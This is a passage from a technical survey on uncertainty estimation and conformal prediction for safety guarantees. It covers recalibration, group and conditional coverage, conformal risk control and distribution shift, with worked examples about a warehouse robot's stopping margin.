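A posterior over the slope helps somewhat. If $b$ is normal with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.1, the average probability far away levels off at the posterior probability that $b$ is positive, which is 99.4%. But if variational inference shrinks the standard deviation to 0.031, as in the earlier example with correlated weights, the limit is indistinguishable from 100%.

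The true probability of the wider class approaches 100% at large radii, as the networks' probabilities do. In the second dataset, the true log-odds of that class are exactly linear in the radius, $r/4 - 2.08$, and a ReLU network also extrapolates linearly. In the outer part of that dataset, the networks' probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly. The Gaussian process's 50% was far off as an estimate of how often the wider class occurs there.

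But data from near the centre cannot show whether the pattern continues farther out, so the networks' success was luck. Grefsrud and colleagues ruled out luck by giving both classes the same distribution, which made the correct probability 50% everywhere. In this test, the far-away probabilities from ensembles and dropout varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. The Gaussian process still gave about 50%, but its fitted scale shrank towards zero as data accumulated, so it reported almost no uncertainty anywhere. A user of any of these models would have had no reliable warning.

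Bayesian neural networks can sometimes help detect inputs unlike their training data. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, then compared their uncertainty on digits and on pictures of clothing. An ordinary network gave a random clothing image a higher uncertainty score than a random digit image 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A Bayesian network did so 94% of the time, whether the score was its total uncertainty or only the epistemic part.

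On small colour photographs, with close-ups of textures as the unfamiliar images, total uncertainty reached 97%, about the same as an ordinary network's 96%. The epistemic score, which should respond to unfamiliarity, fell to 56%, barely better than guessing. The colour network started from weights already fitted to a much larger image collection, so the drawn networks may have been too similar for their predictions to differ usefully.

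### Checking epistemic uncertainty

Engineers can check a collision probability by counting collisions, but they have nothing comparable to count for epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the sampled networks give collision probabilities between 1% and 5% at some setting, and thousands of repeated runs show that the true probability is 2%. A range from 0% to 10% would also contain the true value, so engineers can't tell from the runs which range was the right response to the original data. The right range also depends on the prior and the model.

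The same problem affects the weight-space certificates. A bound of 97% refers to one yes-or-no question about one system. To compare such figures with observed frequencies, someone would have to collect certificates for many separate systems and later find out how many were correct.

A test from June 2026 tries to get around this. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, calls a model epistemically calibrated if the variance of its members' predictions equals their average squared distance from the observed frequency. The test groups together cases for which the members gave similar predictions. Let $\phi$ be a member's prediction, $\Delta$ and $V$ the mean and variance over members, and $p$ the frequency of the event in the group. The condition is

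$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\phi)^2\big] = V.$$

But the left-hand side always equals $V + (p-\Delta)^2$, so the variance cancels and the condition reduces to $p = \Delta$. If an event happens half the time, a model whose two members predict 40% and 60% passes, and so does one whose members predict 10% and 90%. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the spread has the right size.

The new test does detect errors that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose a model's average prediction is 50% in two equal-sized groups of cases, and its members agree in one group and disagree in the other. If the event happens 30% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second, it happens 50% of the time overall, so an ordinary calibration test shows no error, while the new test shows an error in both groups. This is useful, but it is still a check of the average prediction, only a finer one. Similarly, Hoarau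 proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives.

The paper also discusses an objection by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), who call common estimates of epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete" because disagreement between models doesn't reveal errors the models share. For example, ReLU networks may all extrapolate in the same direction.

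In Hoarau's experiments, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated in the new sense on two overlapping normal clusters, where its assumption of a straight boundary between the classes holds. On ten yes-or-no tasks made from colour photographs, where the assumption fails, it beat only random forests. Dropout and a close variant did well. The test needs a lot of data because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of members. Ten members with predictions in ten bins each give $10^{10}$ groups, most of them empty.

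### What recalibration repairs

Engineers can correct miscalibrated probabilities with data that the network did not see in training. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant $T$, chosen to minimise the log loss on these held-out data. With $T = 2$, a stated 98% becomes 87.5%. If a network is consistently overconfident, adjusting this one number can correct most of the error on data similar to the held-out set.

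Temperature scaling leaves the order of the predictions unchanged. If a collision detector ranks a dangerous action as safer than a harmless one, it will still do so after scaling, and a guardrail that blocks the riskiest 1% of actions will block the same ones. It also doesn't prevent near-certainty far from the data, since $(a+br)/T$ grows without limit just as $a + br$ does. In the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but did worse than other methods under distribution shift.

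Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that a single constant also cannot correct aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. An ensemble may overstate the first and understate the second, so that any change of temperature improves some predictions and worsens others. Their method divides every member's log-odds by one constant and multiplies the members' distances from their average by another, $c_2$.

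For example, suppose two ensemble members give log-odds of 2 and 2 for a familiar input, and 2 and 6 for an unfamiliar one. The average probabilities are 88% and 94%, so the ensemble is more confident about the unfamiliar input, and no temperature applied to the averages can reverse that. With $c_2 = 3$, the log-odds for the unfamiliar input become −2 and 10, and its average probability falls to 56%, while the familiar input stays at 88%. On text classification tasks, the method reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing methods. It seems worth using whenever an ensemble already exists. But engineers still choose $c_2$ from familiar data, so the correction is right on unfamiliar data only if the members' disagreement grows in step with their errors.

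In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether recalibrated uncertainty still fits compounds unlike those in the training data. They trained networks to predict the formation energy of materials, leaving out all compounds that contained a particular element. They then recalibrated the uncertainty on held-out familiar compounds and applied the same correction to the compounds with the missing element. When the missing element was iron, the average error rose only from 0.037 eV per atom on familiar compounds to 0.064 on iron compounds. When it was fluorine, the error rose from 0.036 to 1.091, so error bars that fit the familiar compounds would have to be about 30 times wider to fit the fluorine compounds.

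In the fluorine experiment, a flexible correction using a small neural network nearly eliminated miscalibration on familiar compounds, but a cruder scaling rule worked slightly better on the fluorine compounds. Across all the materials and models, recalibration had uneven effects on unfamiliar data, sometimes increasing miscalibration there while reducing it on familiar data. The errors on familiar compounds were almost the same in the iron and fluorine experiments, so they could not be used to predict which element would cause problems.

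## Conformal prediction: coverage without trusting the model

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set a margin of error, not to improve the model's stated probabilities as recalibration does. Its coverage guarantee holds even if the model is bad.

### From past errors to a margin

The most common version is split conformal prediction. The warehouse robot's program predicts a stopping distance $\hat y(x)$ from the speed, load and other conditions $x$. For this robot, the method works as follows.

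1. Fit the program on one set of runs and freeze it.
2. Make $n$ further runs and give each a score that is larger the worse the prediction. Here the score is the actual stopping distance minus the predicted one, because only an underestimate is dangerous.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. The brackets mean rounding up.
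4. On a new run, predict that the robot will stop within $\hat y(x) + \hat q$.

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the margin is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 12 cm and the program predicts 80 cm, the robot starts braking at least 92 cm before the obstacle.

The prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at most the threshold, $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}$. For an image classifier, a common score is one minus the probability the network gives to label $y$, so the set contains every label with probability at least $1 - \hat q$.

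The proof needs only ranks. Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ the score of the new run, and suppose there are no ties. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$ scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is at most the $k$-th smallest of the other $n$ exactly when its rank among all $n+1$ is $k$ or lower. Therefore

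$$\mathbb{P}\big[S_{n+1} \le \hat q\big] = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

For 99 runs this is exactly 95/100. Ties can only raise the coverage, and rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$.

The proof assumes nothing about the program, so a bad program makes the margin wider but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. If the program's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the margin will be about 4.9 cm. If it instead ignores its inputs and always predicts the average distance, and actual distances vary with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the margin will be about 33 cm and will still suffice 95% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even scores made of random noise give valid sets, though useless ones.

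Engineers can also apply this procedure to a Bayesian model. They divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation $u(x)$ for that case, and use $\hat y(x) + \hat q\,u(x)$ as the limit. If the model assumes noise of 1 cm when the truth is 3 cm, the threshold $\hat q$ comes out near 4.9, compared with the 1.6 they would use if they trusted the model. The margin is still wider in cases where the model predicts more uncertainty, but the calibration runs set its scale.

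The engineers must freeze the program before they calibrate it. If they calibrate two frozen programs and keep the one with smaller errors on the calibration runs, as in an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the guarantee no longer holds, because the choice favours a program whose calibration errors happen to be small. Exchangeability is also hard to verify and often fails in practice, as Correia and Louizos (2025) note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*.

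### The spread between calibration sets

The 95% is an average over calibration sets, and for independent runs with continuous scores one can work out the whole distribution around it. Replace each score by the share of possible scores below it. These shares are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the errors look like, and the realised coverage is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ of them. It therefore has a Beta distribution,

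$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

For the 99 calibration runs, coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/101}$, or 2.2 percentage points. The margin covers less than 95% of future runs in 44% of calibration sets, and less than 90% in 2.5% of them. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration cases enough for most purposes. With that many cases and a promised coverage of 90%, actual coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

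A two-level guarantee accounts for the spread by using a higher score as the margin. The $k$-th score covers less than 95% of future runs exactly when at least $k$ of the 99 scores fall among the smallest 95% of possible scores. This happens with probability 44% for the 95th score, 12% for the 97th and 3.9% for the 98th. Engineers who use the 98th score can therefore be more than 95% confident that their calibration set gives a margin that covers at least 95% of future runs. This margin is wider, covering 98% of runs on average, and the guarantee requires independent runs, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

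Not splitting the data also reduces the spread. Full conformal prediction adds the new case to the data with each possible outcome in turn, refits the model each time, and keeps the outcomes whose scores do not rank too high. A classifier with 1,000 labels needs 1,000 refits per image. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) first remove unlikely labels with a procedure that takes little compute, then refit only for the rest. The first step has a failure allowance of 0.5%, and the allowances for the two steps add up to the total α. In their tests, coverage was more stable than with split methods.

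That stability is an empirical finding about their classifiers, and no theorem guarantees it for full conformal prediction in general. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that when inputs are continuous, one can construct a score that gives zero coverage on nearly a fraction α of datasets. The score is highly artificial, but the split version still seems better for a safety certificate because the spread of its coverage across datasets is known in advance.

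A small $\alpha$ requires many calibration runs. If $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, then $k = n+1$, but there are only $n$ scores, so the threshold is infinite. The new score is the largest with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the data do not limit how large it could then be. With 99 runs, the engineers cannot get a finite margin for any $\alpha$ below 1%. A robot that needs a 95% chance of no failures in 1,000 independent actions can fail on at most about one action in 19,500, so it needs about 19,500 calibration runs. It needs about 58,400 for 95% confidence that the threshold from its particular calibration set achieves that failure rate. Engineers who want such a small $\alpha$ from 99 runs have to assume a shape for the tail of the errors, so the guarantee again depends on a model.

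### Who gets the 95%

In the earlier example, the margin was still large enough for 59% of the runs on wet floors. A smaller group can lose its coverage entirely. Suppose that in 4% of its runs the robot carries a half-full tank, and the liquid sloshes forward and pushes the robot farther. If the margin is never large enough for these runs but is large enough for 99% of the others, overall coverage is still $0.96 \times 0.99 \approx 0.95$.

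This can easily happen with 99 calibration runs. About four of them will carry tanks, and these will have the largest errors. The procedure uses the 95th smallest score as its margin. Four scores lie above it, so the margin falls just below the errors of the dangerous group.

A constant-width margin makes such outcomes more likely because it understates uncertainty in hard cases and overstates it in easy ones, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*. Dividing errors by $u(x)$ helps if the model assigns larger values of $u(x)$ to hard cases, but nothing guarantees that it does.

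The ideal would be coverage of 95% at every particular input:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big] \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x \text{ and every distribution.}$$

The impossibility result from 2012, mentioned earlier, rules this out for continuous inputs. Pick any input $x$ and any outcome $y$, even an absurd one such as a stopping distance of a kilometre. Imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that one run in a billion has exactly this input and outcome. In the second world, $y$ is the only outcome that ever occurs at $x$, so the method must include $y$ in its set at $x$ with probability at least 95%. But 99 runs from the two worlds will almost always look the same, so the method must include $y$ about as often in the real world. The same argument applies to every other $y$, so the set must be infinitely long at least 95% of the time.

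*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) credits this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports similar limits for the average outcome at each input. A useful band for the average gap at every braking setting therefore needs something like the smoothness assumptions of the Gaussian process bounds.

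Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $p$ of cases. A crude way to get it is to run the ordinary procedure with the allowance $\alpha p$ instead of $\alpha$. Even if all the failures fall in one group, its failure rate is then at most $\alpha p / p = \alpha$. For groups of at least 10%, this requires 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. They proved that for continuous inputs, no method can produce substantially narrower intervals on average. To protect every possible group the size of the tank runs, the engineers would need an allowance of 0.2% and at least 499 calibration runs.

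### Coverage for groups chosen in advance

Engineers can guarantee coverage for each group if they name the groups before they calibrate. The simplest way is to set a separate threshold for each group. The rank argument works within a group just as it does overall, so each group gets its own 95% guarantee.

The $1/(n+1)$ limit now applies to each group as well. At α = 5%, a finite threshold requires at least 19 runs with tanks, but the 99 calibration runs contain about four, so the procedure gives the tank runs an infinite margin. The engineers do not yet have enough data to let the robot carry tanks. They could make 475 runs in total to get about 19 with tanks, or make only 15 more tank runs under normal working conditions, since each threshold depends only on runs from its own group.

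Groups may also overlap, such as "heavy load" and "wet floor". Barber and colleagues then compute a threshold for every group that has enough calibration runs, and give each new case the largest threshold among the groups that contain it. The margins stay reasonable if the family of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. One natural family is the set of all balls, where each ball contains the cases similar to a given one. With $d$ input numbers and $n$ cases, they proved that a method which covers this family under exchangeability is no better than the crude fix once $d \ge 2n+1$. For a camera image of 10,000 pixels, this applies whenever there are fewer than 5,000 cases.

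One can replace groups by a class of weighting functions $w(x) \ge 0$ and require

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\}\big] \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(X)\big] \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in the class.}$$

A weight that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside makes the requirement the same as coverage for that group. A weight proportional to the load requires 95% coverage in a hypothetical warehouse where heavier loads are proportionally more common. Engineers can meet the requirement for every weight in a small class, such as linear functions of the load, by fitting a threshold that is also a linear function of the load. If the class contains every function, the impossibility result applies again.

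### From a prediction set to a safe action

A prediction set says nothing about safety until someone attaches a rule for acting on it. The usual rule is to act only if the action would be safe for every outcome in the set, and otherwise to fall back on something known to be safe, such as standing still. An accident then requires the true outcome to lie outside the set, so

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\text{the robot acts and the action is unsafe}\big] \le \alpha,$$

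provided that acting on the prediction does not itself change the outcomes.

As with procedures that may decline to issue a certificate, the bound limits unsafe actions as a share of all cases, including those in which the robot does not act. A 95% certificate allows unsafe actions in up to 5% of all cases, so if the robot acts in only one case in five, up to 25% of its actions could be unsafe.

For rare hazards, the choice of which group the coverage guarantee applies to matters more than the choice of α. Suppose a robot drives on unless the label "person" is in the prediction set for its camera image, and 1% of images show a person. A classifier with 95% coverage overall could omit "person" from the set every time there is one. Engineers should calibrate by label, comparing the score for "person" only with the scores of calibration images that show people. When an image shows a person,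 the chance that the set omits "person" is then at most 5%. With fewer than 19 calibration images of people, the set always includes "person", so the robot fails safely by never moving.

More elaborate systems stack several probabilities. Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, simulated a drone that has to overtake another and fly through a gate. A learned function marks the starting states from which the drone will succeed. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a state where the mark is likely to be wrong, simulates the flight and corrects the function. Conformal prediction adjusts the estimate of where the marks are wrong. The final guarantee has three levels:

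$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{calibration}}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{\text{samples}}\big[\mathbb{P}_{\text{new state}}[\text{wrong mark}] \le \epsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta\Big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The innermost probability is over a new state drawn uniformly from all states, but a racing drone will visit some states far more than others. So ε can be small even if many marks along the racing line are wrong. The outermost level also requires the conformal bound to hold for all states at once, and the rank argument alone proves it only for a single new state.

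### Bounding a loss instead of an error rate

Coverage treats a scratched shelf and a wrecked robot as the same failure. Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no failure with a loss $L_i(\lambda)$, such as the cost in euros of run $i$ when the safety margin is $\lambda$. The loss must never rise as the margin grows, and it must have a known maximum $B$. The rule, which Snell and Griffiths (2025) restate in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, is to choose the smallest margin for which

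$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\lambda) + B\Big) \le \alpha,$$

where α is now the largest expected loss that the engineers will accept. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on the next run is then at most α.

The proof resembles the rank argument. If the engineers also knew the next run's loss, they could choose the smallest margin at which all $n+1$ losses average at most α. By exchangeability, the next run's expected loss at that margin would be at most α. The actual rule uses $B$ in place of the unknown loss, so it never chooses a smaller margin than this, and the bound still holds because a larger margin cannot increase the loss. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the rule allows at most $\alpha(n+1) - 1$ failures among the calibration runs. For 99 runs at 5% that is four, which gives the 95th score again.

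Suppose a collision costs at most €2,000 and the company accepts an expected cost of €50 per run. With 99 calibration runs, a margin qualifies if its total collision cost over those runs is at most $100 \times 50 - 2{,}000$, or €3,000. If a collision could cost €10,000, no margin would qualify even if every calibration run were free of damage, and the company would need at least 199 runs. The lowest expected cost that $n$ runs can guarantee is the worst possible loss divided by $n+1$, just as the lowest miss rate they can guarantee for coverage is $1/(n+1)$.

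### A distribution over losses

Like ordinary conformal coverage, this bound is an average over calibration sets. Snell and Griffiths reinterpret it in Bayesian terms to say more about the set at hand. Sort the losses as $\ell_{(1)} \le \dots \le \ell_{(n)}$ and set $\ell_{(n+1)} = B$. If one knew what share of all possible losses lies between each neighbouring pair, one could bound the expected loss by counting every loss in a gap at the gap's upper end. Nobody knows these shares, but for independent runs with continuous losses they follow a known distribution, the uniform distribution over all ways to divide 1 into $n+1$ parts. Drawing shares $U_1, \dots, U_{n+1}$ from it gives a distribution for the upper bound,

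$$L^+ = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} U_i\,\ell_{(i)}.$$

Each share has mean $1/(n+1)$, so the mean of $L^+$ equals the left-hand side of the risk-control rule. Conformal risk control requires only that this mean be below α. Snell and Griffiths instead choose the margin so that $L^+$ is at most α with, say, 95% probability.

For example, suppose that at some margin 98 of the 99 runs cost nothing and one costs €1,000. The mean of $L^+$ is €30, below the accepted €50, but $L^+$ has a 16% probability of exceeding €50. When the loss can only be 0 or 1, $1 - L^+$ has the same Beta distribution as the realised coverage. The Bayesian rule and the two-level guarantee therefore both lead to the 98th of the 99 scores.

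Snell and Griffiths compared the methods on a program that lists the objects in a photograph, where the loss is the share of objects it misses. They randomly split the data 10,000 times, using 1,000 photographs for calibration each time. The third method in the table is a two-level guarantee based on a general-purpose inequality.

| Method | Splits in which the true loss exceeded the target | Average number of objects listed |
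|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.8% | 2.93 |
| Snell and Griffiths, 95% | 5.1% | 3.04 |
| Two-level guarantee | 0.0% | 3.57 |

Conformal risk control met its guarantee, which covers only the average over calibration sets, but a user with one calibration set had little better than an even chance of meeting the target. Reducing the chance of missing the target to about 5% made the lists only 4% longer, which seems well worth it. The Bayesian rule is much more conservative when there are very few calibration cases. In a synthetic test with ten cases and a target loss of 0.4, its loss exceeded the target in 0.1% of trials and averaged 0.18.

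The method needs independent runs and a correct maximum loss. Snell and Griffiths also state that their bound holds for any prior, which seems too strong. The distribution of the shares is correct before anyone sees the losses, but they keep using it afterwards. An engineer who already knew that 1% of runs cost more than €500 could not keep using it. For example, if the largest loss in her data were €500, she would know that the last share was exactly 1%.

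## Distribution shift: what remains of a guarantee

Suppose the warehouse company computes its safety margin in spring and the robot still uses it in November. The proof covers only runs like those in spring, but by November the floors are wet more often and the brakes have worn. This section covers changes that come from outside the system. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) separates them from shifts that depend on the data already collected, which arise when a system's own actions change the conditions it later encounters. The next section covers those shifts.

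### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but each input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. An increase in wet floors is an example if the program records whether the floor is wet. A uniform Gaussian process bound still holds, because it covers every input and does not depend on how often each one occurs. The posterior of a correctly specified Bayesian neural network also stays correct, but on unfamiliar inputs its predictions depend mostly on the prior. A conformal margin loses its guarantee, because the new run is no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs.

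In label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Suppose people appear in 5% of the robot's camera images instead of 1%. If a Bayesian network correctly gave an image a 20% chance of showing a person before the shift, the correct chance is now 57%, because the posterior was based on the old 1%. A Gaussian process has the same problem, since the average outcome for a given input has changed. Conformal sets lose their overall coverage guarantee, but engineers who calibrated separately for "person" keep the guarantee for that label.

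The relation between input and outcome can also change, which is often called concept shift. For example, worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance at the same speed and load. The Gaussian process band and the network's posterior still describe the old brakes, and the band doesn't widen. In the earlier program, the errors had a standard deviation of 3 cm and the conformal margin was 4.9 cm. If wear adds 3 cm to every stop, coverage falls from 95% to 74%.

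The kind of shift depends partly on what the engineers record. If the program has no input for wet floors, a wetter month looks like a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. In the notation of *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024),

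$$TV(P \,\|\, Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of a run in spring and $Q$ that of a run in November, and suppose the distance is at most $\rho$. For any one set of calibration runs, the margin is a fixed number, so "the margin suffices" is a single event for the new run. Its probability under $Q$ is at most $\rho$ lower than under $P$. Averaging over calibration sets gives

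$$\mathbb{P}_Q[\text{the margin suffices}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}_P[\text{the margin suffices}] - \rho \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\rho.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the guaranteed limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 6%. A stricter margin, with $\alpha = 0.001$, only lowers the limit to 5.1%.

Losses of this size are possible. If 5% of runs move to an oily area where the margin is never large enough, the failure rate becomes $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 5.95\%$. If they move to a carpeted area where the robot always stops early, $\rho$ is the same but the failure rate falls to 0.95%.

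Engineers usually don't know $\rho$, and Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate without the two probability densities. Conformal prediction needs only the probability that a score is below a threshold, so one can replace $\rho$ with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions of the old and new scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives bounds of this type and finds them generally tighter. For example, suppose a software update rounds every recorded error to the nearest centimetre. The total variation distance between the old and new errors is 1, so the bound using $\rho$ is useless, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is below 0.07 if the errors have a standard deviation of 3 cm.

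Measuring this distance still takes many new outcomes. The engineers would need about 740 runs, by a standard inequality, to estimate the new distribution function to within 5 percentage points everywhere with 95% confidence. With that many runs, they could recalibrate instead.

Engineers can instead choose a limit on the shift and calibrate for the worst distribution within it. If they can accept a 5% failure rate and assume $\rho \le 0.03$, they calibrate at $\alpha = 0.02$, which requires at least 49 runs. If $\rho$ could be 0.05 or more, the bound cannot guarantee that rate at any margin.

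The result depends on how the size of the shift is measured. If no event becomes more than twice as probable as before, the failure rate at most doubles, from 1% to 2%. But that assumption rules out the oily area, since an event that had probability zero in spring must still have probability zero. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe methods that cover a general family of distances between distributions by fixing one conservative margin in advance, without data to estimate the size of the shift.

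### Reweighting the old runs

Under covariate shift, engineers can do better if they know how the inputs have changed. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration run the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of input } x \text{ in use}}{\text{density of input } x \text{ in calibration}}.$$

The margin is then the smallest value such that runs with errors at or below it carry at least 95% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new run, whose error is treated as infinite.

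The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose we list all $n+1$ runs without marking the new one. Under exchangeability, each run has probability $1/(n+1)$ of being the new one. Under covariate shift, run $i$ has probability $w(x_i)/\sum_j w(x_j)$, so the weighted rule gives the new run 95% coverage.

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration runs were on wet floors, and the share in use rises from 10% to 40%. With the earlier coverage of 99% on dry floors and 59% on wet ones, the old margin now suffices in only 83% of runs. To correct this, each wet run gets a weight of 4 and each dry run a weight of 2/3. A common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted runs this is worth is

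$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} = \frac{100^2}{200} = 50,$$

so half the calibration data are in effect lost. If all runs in use were on wet floors, a new run would carry 1/11 of the total weight, more than the 5% allowance, and the margin would be infinite. If the calibration data contained no wet runs at all, the weights would not exist. The method therefore needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in use could also have occurred in calibration.

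Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aerofoils, with a promised coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without shift and 82.2% after they made some inputs more common. Weighting with the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%.

The true ratios are rarely available, but engineers can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input the probability $\hat p$ of being new, the estimated weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. This method requires inputs from the new conditions but no outcomes, and it gave 91.0% coverage in the aerofoil test. However, each input in that test had only five variables, and one of the two classifiers had exactly the right form for the artificial shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which makes the weight infinite,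 so the researchers capped its probabilities at 99%. With camera images, a good classifier may give a probability of 0 or 1 almost every time.

Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, allow for errors in the weights. They put a lower and an upper limit on each weight and compute the predictive band for the worst combination. If all the limits hold with 95% probability, the band contains a calibrated forecast with at least that probability. The band widens under stronger shifts and narrows with more data.

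Engineers can sometimes avoid weights by setting separate margins for wet and dry floors. These margins remain valid when the mix of floors changes, as long as the distribution of runs on each type of floor stays the same. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses weights fixed in advance, for example to favour recent runs, with a loss of coverage that depends on the remaining shift. Weighting by likelihood ratios of the inputs doesn't correct for worn brakes, because the distribution of inputs hasn't changed and every weight is 1.

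### Adjusting the margin after every run

Adaptive conformal inference, the method of Gibbs and Candès, makes no assumption about the shift. It replaces $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$ and updates it after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, each failure lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475, which widens the next margin, and each success raises it by 0.00025.

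If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every outcome, so the next case cannot be a failure and $\alpha_t$ rises. Above 1 the set is empty, so the next case must be a failure and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ cases gives

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t - \alpha\Big| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

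This guarantee holds for every possible sequence of data, but it is weak in the short run. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.05$, it allows a failure rate of up to 24% over the first 1,000 runs, and it guarantees a rate within one percentage point of 5% only after 19,100 runs.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the chance of failure on the next run. A robot could fail exactly 5% of the time by using an unlimited margin on 19 of every 20 runs and no margin on the other. If every stop suddenly became much longer, the robot might overrun its margin eleven times in a row before $\alpha_t$ fell below zero. The method suits forecasts whose errors do little harm and are discovered quickly. Gibbs and Candès applied it to the daily volatility of 12 stocks, where it kept coverage over two-year windows close to 90%. A fixed method failed badly on some of the stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial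 crisis.

Their 2021 paper also bounds coverage over shorter periods, but only under extra assumptions, such as a known amount of shift and a model that is never refitted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) says that none of these assumptions can reasonably be expected to hold in practice, and derives a short-term bound without them.

Tight control of the long-run failure rate can make the next case less safe. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, consider methods whose failure rate after $T$ cases must be within $\kappa T^{-\beta}$ of the target $\alpha$. With a constant step size, adaptive conformal inference achieves $\beta = 1$, so the number of failures stays within a constant of $\alpha T$. Independent failures would vary more. If 10,000 runs each fail independently with probability 5%, the number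 of failures varies around 500 with a standard deviation of 22. To hold the number closer than this, a method must compensate for chance variation, so after a stretch with unusually few failures it must shrink its margins until more occur.

Gui and colleagues prove that when conditions are stable, the average error in the next case's coverage can shrink like $T^{-1/2}$ if $\beta \le 1/2$, the same rate as split conformal prediction. For larger $\beta$ it shrinks only like $T^{\beta-1}$, and at $\beta = 1$ it doesn't shrink at all. They achieve these rates by using split conformal prediction and intervening only when the count is about to leave its limits.

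They also consider separate upper and lower limits on the failure rate, and find that any slowdown depends on the looser of the two. A safety engineer has no reason to require a minimum number of failures, so she can drop the lower limit and keep a tight upper one without a slower rate.

### Using data from the new conditions

Fresh runs with known outcomes restore the ordinary guarantee because they come from the same distribution as the next run. The guarantee still holds only on average across cases, which is a particular concern when an old model is applied to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones.

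In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of the new data to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old classifier's answer is right, and the rest for calibration. In one test, a tumour classifier trained at one hospital received 10% of its images from another. With 200 to 2,000 newly labelled images, ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but fell well short of that on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited prediction sets covered these images better and were about the same size on average. The method depends on a good audit model, which is hard to train from very few labels.

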